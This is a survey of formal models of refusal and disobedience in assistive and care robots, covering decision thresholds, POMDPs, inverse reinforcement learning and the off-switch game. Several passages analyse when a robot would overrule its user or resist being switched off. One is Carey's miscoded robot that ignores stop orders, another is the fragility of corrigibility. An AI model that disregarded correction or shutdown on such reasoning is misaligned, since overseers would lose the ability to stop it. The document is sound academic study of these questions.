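# Formal models of robot refusal and disobedience in assistive and care settings

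## What it means for a care robot to refuse, stated as a decision problem

Assistive robots help people with everyday tasks by fetching objects, giving reminders, or guiding someone who cannot see. Such a robot is useful mostly because it does what people tell it to do, but it should sometimes refuse because the instruction would hurt the person who gave it, hurt somebody else, or break a rule. Over roughly the past decade, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have tried to model mathematically when a robot should obey and when it should refuse. Their models differ in many ways, including how they define an instruction, but nearly all of them must specify what the robot knows, what it could do, and how bad each mistake would be.

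Suppose a nursing-home resident in pain tells a robot one evening to bring the painkillers from the cabinet. The robot has recognised her words correctly and can reach the cabinet. However, a carer may already have given her the evening dose, and the record is incomplete. A second dose so soon could harm her, but refusing would leave her in pain, and she is an adult asking for her own tablets.

### Refusal, breakdown and misunderstanding

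A care robot refuses when it deliberately decides not to carry out an instruction that it has understood and could carry out. Suppose a resident asks for her medicine and the robot does not bring the tablets. Its arm may have jammed, its speech recogniser may have mistaken "medicine" for another word, or the cabinet may be empty. None of these is a refusal, though they look like one to the resident.

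In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) set malfunctions aside and concentrate on deliberate non-compliance, but their examples include a household robot with an empty battery and another that cannot make a sandwich because the house has no food. They accept that the machine has no real choice in either case, but keep both in their classification of reasons because the user still needs to know why nothing happened. A decision model has nothing to weigh in these two cases, since the robot cannot comply. Another of their examples is a true refusal. A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water while a second patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest and that patient's own robot is too far away. The nurse robot could fetch the water, but goes to the second patient instead.

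Misunderstanding is harder to separate out because it can look like defiance. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that a machine with no autonomy may seem rebellious to an onlooker merely because it misread an instruction. The distinction matters in practice because a better microphone can fix mishearing, but a robot that hears correctly must still decide whether relieving pain is worth the risk of a double dose.

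Refusal is one form of "deviation", which is any departure from the instruction the robot heard. The robot can also deviate by asking a question, offering something else, alerting a nurse, or acting against the instruction, as a guide dog does when it pulls its handler away from a hole.

### Guide dogs, Asimov's law and rebel agents

Most of this research uses guide dogs as its working example. The Seeing Eye, the first guide-dog school in the United States, opened in 1929, when Konrad Most, a leading German trainer of police and military dogs, demanded unconditional obedience. But a guide dog had to disobey any command that might put it and its handler in danger, which the school called "intelligent disobedience". Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, reconstructs the method from the lectures of the head trainer, Jack Humphrey. Humphrey wanted instructors to speak directional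 commands such as "forward" in a warm tone, so that the dog would feel them as requests it was trusted to follow if it was safe.

At a street crossing, a guide dog and its handler have different jobs. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command to go when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run the light, and stays put until the way is clear. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar division of labour, based on interviews with guide-dog users. The handler knows the route and calls the turns, while the dog can see the path but usually doesn't know the destination. The dog's authority to stop therefore comes from specific information the handler lacks, rather than from better judgment in general.

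That makes the kerb an easier case than most of what happens in a care home. The danger is visible and seconds away, both partners want to reach the other side alive, and they lose almost nothing by waiting. With the painkillers, the harm is uncertain and delayed, and refusing also does some harm.

The other ancestor is Isaac Asimov's fictional Second Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, think this exception is too narrow for assistive robots. A smart cane should steer its user away from a blocked route even if nobody is in danger, and a semi-autonomous wheelchair on a congested road should slow down before any danger is immediate,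 even if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator. The laws also do not account for probabilities. In the painkiller example, fetching the tablets might injure the resident and leaving them in the cabinet lets her suffer, so the First Law, taken literally, would forbid both.

A 2009 revision of the laws makes the people who deploy the robot responsible for safety. It also replaces obedience with responsiveness, meaning that the robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles. If someone gives an order beyond their authority, the robot might politely ask them to have a superior confirm it. Its response to a request for the tablets therefore depends on whether the person asking is the resident, her visiting nephew or the nurse on duty.

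Aha and Coman (2017), in *The AI Rebellion*, define "rebel agents" as AI agents that can object to or reject the goals and courses of action that others assign to them, or challenge how those others behave. The term covers reluctance and protest as well as flat refusal, and Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, list ethics, safety and the correct execution of a task among the purposes of rebellion. The type relevant to a care robot is what they call non-compliance, in which the agent declines a request to adjust its own behaviour. Aha and Coman sketch a trigger in a line of code, which starts a rebellion when a variable named "discontent" exceeds 5. They also observe that such episodes usually arise from a difference in information between the agent and the person, which fits the guide dog well.

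A rebel agent may also act on motives of its own. Mirsky and Stone rule this out for assistive robots. They divide intelligent disobedience into five steps and require it to serve the handler's goals. A robot that declined to fetch its handler's tablets in order to save its battery for a research project would be a rebel agent, but its refusal would not count as intelligent disobedience.

### The parts of the problem

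To turn the resident's request into a decision problem, a modeller has to write down five things.

1. The state, meaning everything about the situation that matters to the choice: whether she has had her dose, how much pain she is in, where the nurse is.
2. The robot's belief, which is a probability for each state the robot cannot rule out.
3. The instruction, which enters as an input alongside the readings from the sensors.
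4. The responses open to the robot.
5. A utility for each outcome, that is, a number for how good or bad it is.

The robot then averages each response's utility over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability, and picks the response with the highest average.

A model that lists only "comply" and "refuse" as responses will make refusal look more necessary than it is. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot disobedience, includes a scene in which a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and state its concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), a study of a care-home case, likewise recommends that a disobeying robot give its reason and, where it can, suggest another solution. In the painkiller case, the robot could ask the resident whether she has had her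 evening dose, call the nurse, or offer to bring the tablets at ten o'clock.

The offer to come back at ten only makes sense if the model has time in it. A Markov decision process, or MDP, supplies that. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy tells the robot what to do in every state, and the best policy earns the largest expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted a little. The value V of a state s then satisfies the Bellman equation:

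V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The sum is over all possible next states. Waiting two hours moves the resident from a state in which the tablets may be dangerous to one in which they are safe. The second term in the brackets includes the value of reaching that safer state, which a model of a single moment cannot represent.

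Kim and colleagues modeled their robot guide dog as an MDP. The robot's input combines the person's cue ("go straight", "turn left") with depth images and laser readings. The reward grows with the distance the person travels. It falls as the person's heading drifts from the commanded one beyond a set tolerance, and it also falls with collisions and time. The researchers added a filter, an "action shield", which predicts where the robot and person will be at the next step and suppresses moves that look likely to end in a collision. In simulation with ideal sensors, 32% of runs were free of collisions without the shield and 96% with its best setting. With noisy sensors, the figures were 52% and 84%. A large enough reward for obeying can outweigh a collision penalty, but it cannot restore an action that a strict filter has removed.

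### When the robot cannot see the whole state

An MDP assumes that the robot knows which state it is in, but the robot in the nursing home does not know whether the resident has had her dose. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) sets out the standard version, which adds a set of possible observations, the probability of each observation in each state, and a starting belief. After every action and observation, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Its policy maps beliefs to actions because it cannot observe the state directly.

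Say the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the resident has already had her dose. It checks the log of the medicine dispenser, which is right 85% of the time either way. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) If the log shows no dose, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.85) ≈ 0.04.

If the log shows a dose, the same calculation gives about 0.59. Checking the log may well change what the robot ought to do, even though it changes nothing in the resident's body.

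Actions like this, which provide little besides information, are the main reason to use POMDPs. In the textbook example, which Lauri and colleagues use, an agent faces two doors. Opening one gains a treasure worth 10 points, and opening the other reveals a tiger and loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would still lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door that seems safe, so it should listen again. If the second result agrees with the first, the chance of being right rises to about 97%, and opening that door gains nearly 7 points on average.

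*Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2012) describes a similar model that controlled Pearl, a robotic assistant in a nursing home near Pittsburgh. The model's 576 states combined features such as the positions of the robot and the person, the battery level, and the person's request. Pearl could easily confuse "get me the time" with "get me my medicine", so the designers had to balance the nuisance of a clarifying question against the harm of carrying out the wrong command. In a sample dialogue, Pearl earned 50 points for delivering the right service and lost between 1 and 5 for asking a clarifying question. Wrong movements and wrong reminders carried large penalties.

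In simulation, a version of the controller that assumed it could observe everything often answered the wrong query. An approximate method that could not plan to gather information did worse because it kept choosing to do nothing. To a resident, this would have looked like stubborn refusal, but the planner simply could not account for the value of asking a question. The full controller asked questions when it was uncertain, and all six residents who tried it over two days completed their scenarios after a five-minute introduction. Only the full controller was tested on the robot in this small trial, so the methods were compared only in simulation.

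Pearl was mostly uncertain about what the person had said, and once it knew, it complied. A robot that can refuse needs the same methods to handle uncertainty about what will happen if it does exactly what the person said.

### The simplest threshold

Strip the problem down to two responses and two states. Fetching the tablets is either harmless or harmful, and the robot puts the probability of harm at p. If it complies and all is well, the outcome is worth B. If it complies and the tablets do harm, the loss is H. If it refuses, the cost is K, whichever state turns out to be true. Then

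- complying is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average;
- refusing is worth −K.

The robot should comply as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Moving p to one side gives the rule:

comply when p ≤ (B + K) / (B + H).

If B = 1, K = 1 and H = 19, a harmful dose is nineteen times as bad as relief from pain is good, and the threshold is 2/20, or 0.1. A robot that begins with p = 0.2 should refuse if it has to decide at once. If it checks the log first and finds no dose, p drops to 0.04 and it should fetch the tablets.

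With a threshold of 0.1, the robot refuses every request to which it assigns a risk just over 10%. If it estimates those risks correctly, about nine in ten of these requests are harmless, and refusing them is a false refusal. These false refusals result from weighting harm nineteen times as heavily as benefit, not from a fault in the robot.

K moves the threshold in the other direction. With B and H fixed, each extra unit of K raises it by 0.05. At K = 0, where refusing carries no penalty, the robot should comply only up to a risk of 0.05. The limit rises to 0.2 at K = 3 and 0.5 at K = 9. Once K reaches H, the robot should always comply, because refusing is then at least as bad as the worst outcome of complying. *When Robots Say No* includes this always-comply policy as a baseline for measuring the harm of blind obedience.

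K certainly includes untreated pain. It may also include the resident's loss of a say over her own medicine and any loss of her trust in the robot. Two designers could agree on every fact about the drug and still program opposite behaviour because they disagree about K.

They could also disagree about when K applies. The rule above counts K against every refusal, including those that prevent harm, so it treats overruling a person as a wrong even when the robot is right. Someone who thinks that a justified refusal wrongs nobody would count K only when the instruction was harmless, and the threshold would become (B + K) / (B + K + H). This barely changes the threshold at K = 1 (0.095 instead of 0.1), but at K = 9 it is 0.34 instead of 0.5, and it stays below 1 however large K is.

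Adding a third response changes the robot's decision rule more than any adjustment of K. Suppose the robot can call the nurse, who knows for certain whether the resident has had her dose, and suppose the delay and bother of calling count as a loss of Q = 0.5. The robot then complies or refuses according to the answer. Calling beats complying when p is above Q/(H − K), which is about 0.03, and it beats refusing when p is below 1 − Q/(B + K), which is 0.75. These two thresholds replace the single one at 0.1, and in the wide range between them the robot should call before it complies or refuses. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) similarly derived two thresholds for a physician choosing whether to withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once, based on the probability of disease.

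Checking a source can help even if the source is sometimes wrong. Suppose the dispenser log is wrong 15% of the time. At p = 0.2, complying at once is worth −3 and refusing is worth −1. Checking the log and then following the rule is worth −0.18 before subtracting the burden of the check, so the robot should check if that burden is less than 0.82. When asking is easy and someone competent can answer, outright refusal is the best choice in few cases in the model. At three in the morning, with the nurse busy on another floor, Q is much larger, and the band where asking is best narrows or disappears.

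### What kind of thing is an instruction?

So far, the resident's instruction has done little more than name the task. Models differ on what else it should do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) treats an order as evidence of what the person wants, so the request itself changes the robot's beliefs about how much good the tablets would do. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), an order is more like a proposal, because the person moves first and the robot, which may know of hazards the person cannot see, responds. Other researchers treat an instruction as a request that must pass a series of tests. If it fails one, compliance is ruled out, however large the benefit. Others give obedience a weight alongside health and safety, which is roughly what K does. If the resident is capable of deciding about her own medicine, her instruction may bind the robot and rule out refusal, whatever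 the value of p.

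## Instructions as evidence of what the person wants

People often leave part of what they want unsaid, and a good helper infers the rest. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that does this when a request is vague. When a university receptionist says "Hey robot, assist the student", the robot proposes walking the student to the washroom, because it has learned that the receptionist tends to ask for help with tasks that involve walking. The robot is not disobeying, because the receptionist did not specify how to help.

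The same kind of inference can also count against a clear instruction. If a robot has good grounds to believe that a resident wants one thing and she orders another, the order may be a mistake. Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell model this possibility in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, the person and the robot share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, but she sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them, so the robot treats each order as noisy evidence of what she wants.

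### The supervision POMDP

Milli and colleagues call their model a supervision POMDP. The robot can observe the state of the world but not the person's preferences. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot takes that action or a different one. Every action has features, such as how long it takes or how much walking it involves. A list of weights, θ, records how much the person cares about each feature, and the reward for an action is the weighted sum of its features. The robot infers the weights that would explain the person's orders, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

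To do that, it needs an assumption about how people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues assume that the person is "noisily rational":

P(she orders a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect if the robot takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures how erratic she is. When β is close to 0 she always gives the best order, and when it is very large she orders at random. In between, she makes costly mistakes less often than trivial ones. (Some of the later papers define β the other way round, with high values for rational people. Here a low β always means a rational person.)

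The robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the person ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from making its own choice instead of following the order. "Autonomy" here means the robot's independence, not the person's authority over her own life. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive one.

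### Bed or armchair

Suppose a robot can help a resident to bed (A) or back to her armchair (B). It has never worked with her, but most residents go to bed at this hour, so it starts with a probability of 0.8 that she prefers bed. The option she prefers is worth one unit of reward more to her than the other. She tells the robot to take her to the armchair.

If she does prefer the armchair, the chance that she orders it is e^(1/β) times the chance that she would have ordered it by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives

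P(she prefers the armchair) = 0.2 e^(1/β) / (0.2 e^(1/β) + 0.8).

With β = 2, this is about 0.29, and the robot takes her to bed. With β = 0.5, it is about 0.65, and the robot takes her to the armchair. The robot's choice changes at β = 1/ln 4, or about 0.72.

At that value of β, she orders what she prefers 80% of the time, and the robot's initial guess would be right equally often. In a choice like this one, the robot obeys if her orders are more reliable than its own guess. At β = 0.5, her orders are right 88% of the time. At β = 2, they are right only 62% of the time, so a robot that took every such resident to bed would satisfy 80% of them, while an obedient robot would satisfy 62%. The autonomy advantage is the difference, about 0.18.

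That gain is an average over many residents. The robot still puts to bed the one in five who would rather sit up for a while if they ask only once, however clearly. Each repeated request multiplies the odds that they prefer the armchair by e^(1/β). At β = 2, a second request raises the probability to 0.40 and a third raises it to 0.53, at which point the robot complies.

### Why the optimal robot disobeys anyone who makes mistakes

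At β = 0.5 the robot obeyed, even though the resident still gets about one order in eight wrong. But if she asked for bed yesterday and asks for the armchair tonight, the two orders cancel out, the probability that she prefers bed returns to 0.8, and the robot disobeys tonight's order and takes her to bed.

Milli and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal robot obeys blindly if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, her order is the best action under every set of preferences that could have led her to give it, so the robot doesn't need to identify which set is hers. If she does make mistakes, a robot that keeps learning will eventually know her preferences well enough to recognise some mistaken orders, and it will get more reward by not carrying them out.

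They also prove that the optimal robot's expected performance is never worse than an obedient robot's. In the long run, any robot whose estimate settles on the person's true preferences follows an order only when it is the best one available.

These results assume that the robot's model is right. Its prior must not rule out the person's true preferences, its account of her mistakes must be correct, and her preferences must never change. Even in the bedtime example, a resident who asked for bed yesterday and the armchair today may have changed her mind, but a model with fixed preferences has to treat one of the orders as a mistake.

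Later work relaxes this assumption. The model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* is an assistance game, in which a robot helps someone whose goal it has to infer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to differ from one round to the next. However, the whole sequence of preferences must be settled before the first round, so the model excludes the possibility that living with the robot changes what the person wants.

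### Half a cup of tea

Milli and colleagues simulated how a robot's obedience changes as it learns. In the standard set-up, each simulated person had ten randomly drawn preference weights and chose among ten actions with ten features each, with β = 2. Each round was a new choice, unaffected by the robot's earlier actions. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable and ignoring any prior.

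The robot earned more reward than a blindly obedient one. Its advantage rose towards its maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. When the simulated person was more erratic, the advantage was eventually larger but took longer to develop, because her orders carried less information.

A maximum-likelihood robot is more obedient at the start than one with a strong prior. In the bedtime example, it would take the resident to the armchair the first time she asked, whatever β was, because a request for the armchair is always more likely from someone who prefers it. In general, it follows a first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice, provided the designer caps the size of the weights. Setting β wrong doesn't change its behavior, because a different β scales all the estimated weights together and leaves the ranking of the actions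 unchanged. But if the designer of the optimal robot sets β at 2 when the true value is 0.5, that robot puts the resident to bed when it should have obeyed her.

Mistakes about which features matter are more serious. For example, a robot may be able to bring a resident no tea, half a cup or a full cup, while its model contains only one feature, the amount of tea. Under that model, a full cup is best if she likes tea and no tea is best if she dislikes it, so the robot will never bring half a cup, even if she orders it. But her hands shake, and she spills full cups. Once the designer adds a feature for spilling, half a cup can be the best choice, and her order makes sense under the model.

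In the simulations, too, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been. In some cases their advantage became negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that just obeyed. Unnecessary features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, but it still reached the maximum advantage in the end. A designer who isn't sure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

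Designers could easily leave out a feature for the person's control over how the robot helps. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that users of physically assistive robots value this control and can experience a fully autonomous system as a loss of agency. A robot without this feature would count a perfectly poured cup as a success even if the resident had wanted to pour it herself. In the threshold model of the previous section, leaving it out is the same error as setting K, the cost of refusing, too low.

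Milli and colleagues also devised a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which was ten orders long in the simulations. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. With a good model, it nearly always should. If it often doesn't, as with a resident who keeps asking for half a cup, the robot treats its model as incomplete and goes on obeying. In simulation, robots with this test did better than plain maximum-likelihood robots when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

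The test can fail to catch a faulty robot. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and gives both the same name. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but then carries out the worse action every time. A care robot that treated two strengths of the same painkiller as one item would have this fault.

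*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) examines how errors in a model of a person's behavior affect inferences about what she wants. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inference. Under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the inference error grows only in proportion to the model error, so better models of people reliably lead to better inferences.

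Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to follow orders, because a robot with a good model of human preferences can do better than an obedient one. For now, they think robots should err on the side of obedience, because these models are almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and a wrong model tends to make a robot overconfident. This argument for obedience depends on the robot's ignorance of what people want, so it weakens as the models improve, and it does not establish that a resident has a right to have her order followed.

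### The order to stop

The instruction to switch off matters more than most, because people use it to correct a robot that has gone wrong. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is trying to serve a person would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

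If she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. By waiting, the robot keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two moves, and strictly better as long as the robot gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U. The robot's uncertainty about what she wants is enough to make it wait, without a special rule about off switches.

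The argument weakens once she can make mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves, is

Δ = σ² × (how strongly her decision responds to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

The robot waits if Δ is positive. Δ rises with the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants and falls as the person becomes more erratic. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

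Even a small chance of error can make acting without asking the better choice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a software assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, since it avoids the one case in ten in which she would dislike the hotel. Because asking gains only half a unit, booking without asking is better if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, whether because she misspeaks or because the assistant mishears her.

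Neth also distinguishes listening to someone from deferring to her. An assistant that defers must do what Alice says. An assistant that only listens can hear her answer and then decide for itself, and when the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, it books the hotel whatever she says. The robot in a supervision POMDP only listens in this sense, since it considers every order but isn't bound by any. Designers make the robot uncertain to avoid the impossible job of writing down exactly what people want. Neth's deeper worry is that if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, and a good prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down.

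*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the original result to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. The robot should wait rather than act if the harm she would prevent by stopping bad actions outweighs the benefit she would lose by stopping good ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

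*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows how small changes to the off-switch game can remove the robot's reason to defer. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and a corrigible robot is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) The original result assumes that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that giving feedback takes her no effort. None of these assumptions holds in a care home, where the robot is there every day and a tired resident may find each question a burden.

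Faulty programming can also defeat the argument. Carey imagines a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In one case in ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, and the robot calculates 54 instead of −50. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders and ignores an order to stop, because nothing she says could change its calculation. If the stop command is hard-wired, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down when it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This safeguard fails if the robot can gain a little by avoiding the situation in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module in a robot that has no incentive to get around it.

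### When each knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In the painkiller example, however, the resident knows how bad her pain is, but only the robot has read the dispenser log. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the model to such cases in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that even when the person is perfectly rational, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

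In the paper's main example, an assistant has code to delete a person's files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system gains 3 points on the old one and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and loses 1 point, while new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best policy is to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she then knows that any code it asks about is new.

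Giving the person more information can mean that the assistant should ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. If she knows the full number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. Her extra knowledge lets them divide the work more effectively, with less deference from the assistant.

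They also prove that if the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it leaves the decision to her. In practice, a robot could say "the log shows a dose at six o'clock", which gives a rational resident the information that might have justified refusing and lets her decide for herself. The proof assumes that she understands the entry and can weigh it against her pain. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a preference-inferring robot respects a request to shut down, including that the robot knows what the person has observed and that she never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

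Some designers prefer that deference not depend on what the robot infers about the person's wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate utilities in strict order of priority, with deference to people ranked above success at the task. The agent provably accepts correction in the partially observable off-switch game. A care robot designed this way would lose the autonomy advantage, since it would also defer when the person was making a mistake.

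Another way to make robots easier to correct is to change how they interpret people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks left to place, the shape she wants needs both at the side, and the other shape needs one at the side and one on top. She puts a block at the side, which is correct for either shape. A robot that takes her move at face value, and that began more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, will now finish the wrong shape. She can do nothing to prevent it, even if she is perfectly rational. (This doesn't contradict the theorem about obeying rational people, because she is placing her own block and not telling the robot where to put its one.)

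A robot that treats the person's move as a deliberate signal does better. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have shown this clearly by placing her block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the first shape. She can then correct the robot whatever it believed at the start. The calculation assumes that she considers how the robot will interpret her moves, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot responds better to people even if they don't consider this.

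### A resident with dementia

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show why a machine should sometimes not defer. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that the same argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. A resident with dementia falls between the two. She may reason badly about the date but well about what she likes to eat, and unlike a toddler she has had decades to form her preferences.

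A designer who follows Milli and colleagues would probably represent her with a high β. In the earlier choice between bed and armchair, a β of 5 means that her orders are right 55% of the time. Overcoming the robot's initial guess takes more than β × ln 4 requests, so she has to ask for the armchair seven times. Until then, the robot acts on what most other residents want. If it does eventually learn her preferences, it will disobey 45% of her orders in choices like this one. The model therefore gives the robot most reason to disobey the people it rates as least rational, and the robot also takes longest to learn their preferences.

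A single β describes anyone crudely, and her especially, because the capacity to make a decision varies with the decision and the time of day. Many mistakes in dementia are also systematic rather than random. Suppose she asks the robot every afternoon to unlock the front door because she believes she has to collect her children from school, although they are in their fifties. The request makes sense given what she believes. A robot that treats each repetition as independent evidence assigns a higher probability each time to her wanting to go out, and eventually it unlocks the door. The same assumption that makes the robot too slow to take her to the armchair therefore also makes it let her out too readily.

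A maximum-likelihood robot solves part of the problem. Its actions don't depend on the β its designer assumed, so a diagnosis would not by itself make it less obedient. It would take her to the armchair the first time she asked, but it would still treat her daily request for the door as evidence that she wants to go out.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give a better reply in *Human irrationality*, arguing that the fault lies in treating irrationality as noise. They simulated people with specific biases, such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and tested how well a robot could infer their preferences. A robot with the right model of the bias often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one simulated grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not she also values a smaller one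 nearby. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward if she values it at all, so her route shows whether she does. In small random problems, all but one of the types of bias they tested improved inference at some strength, given enough data.

When the robot mistook a person's bias for random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. But in many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise.

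For the resident at the door, this means modelling her false belief. A robot that recognises she thinks it is forty years ago can infer that she wants her children to be safe, and offer to ring her daughter. The robot can then learn a good deal from her request about what matters to her, and a high β no longer describes her accurately.

This answers the objection in principle, but Chan and colleagues studied simulated people, each with one bias of constant strength. A resident may be clear-headed at breakfast and confused by four o'clock. A robot that wrongly concludes that she holds a false belief could dismiss an order she means. Without a tested model of her confusion, the advice to err towards obedience makes sense in the armchair case, where a mistake would lose her an hour's sleep. At the front door, a mistake could kill her, so the robot should call a carer.

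## Intelligent disobedience in an elderly care home

When a resident asks a robot to unlock the front door and it calls a carer instead, the robot is acting on a goal it already had, to keep her safe. The models in the previous section can't easily represent such a goal, because their robots learn what matters from the person's orders. Mirsky and Stone (2021) start from such a goal in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*. They want an assistant to act as a "knowledgeable extension of its handler", serving what the person lastingly wants even when a particular instruction conflicts with it.

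Mirsky and Stone's test case is a robot that could replace a guide dog. When a guide dog stalls, its handler says "hop up" to get it moving, but a trained dog ignores the command if a car is coming. Most electronic aids for blind people can only give warnings. Mirsky and Stone want a robot that can physically hold its handler back and make the final decision in certain dangerous situations.

A safety limit alone does not meet Mirsky and Stone's definition of intelligent disobedience. A smart wheelchair that keeps its user from hitting a wall restricts her, but they don't count it because it doesn't need to infer where she is trying to go. By the same standard, the action shield on Kim and colleagues' robot guide dog would not count.

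### Five steps to a refusal

Mirsky and Stone divide the decision into five steps. They describe the steps in words, so the inputs and outputs in this table are a reconstruction, but the measures of success are theirs.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Facts about the surroundings and the robot's abilities; evidence of what people value | Standing goals, such as the handler's safety, and the balance between them | Accuracy, precision and efficiency in learning the goals |
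| Local objectives | Speech, controller signals, answers to questions | What the handler wants now | The same, plus the handler's own impressions |
| Plan recognition | The current goal, the handler's words and actions, a model of what she believes | How she means to reach the goal | Recognising plans in new places; telling rival explanations apart |
| Consistency check | The recognised plan and both sets of goals | Conflict or no conflict | Catching conflicts efficiently and in time; share of conflicts resolved without disobeying |
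| Mediation | The conflict, the alternatives, a forecast of how the response will affect the handler | A response | Safe, efficient and explainable disobedience overall |

At a street crossing, the standing goal is to keep the handler safe and the current goal is to reach her destination. Several crossings may lead there, so the robot works out which one she has in mind. It finds that an approaching car makes it unsafe to step out, and then either waits for the car to pass or leads her to another crossing. It must also judge how much force to use, since a handler drifting towards the edge of the pavement needs a gentler correction than one about to walk in front of a car.

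If the plan merely fails to serve the handler's current goal, the robot can ask what she meant or explain the mismatch, which may resolve the conflict before the robot disobeys. If that doesn't work, or if the plan conflicts with a strict standing goal, the robot rules the plan out. For strict goals, the check is therefore a filter, like the action shield.

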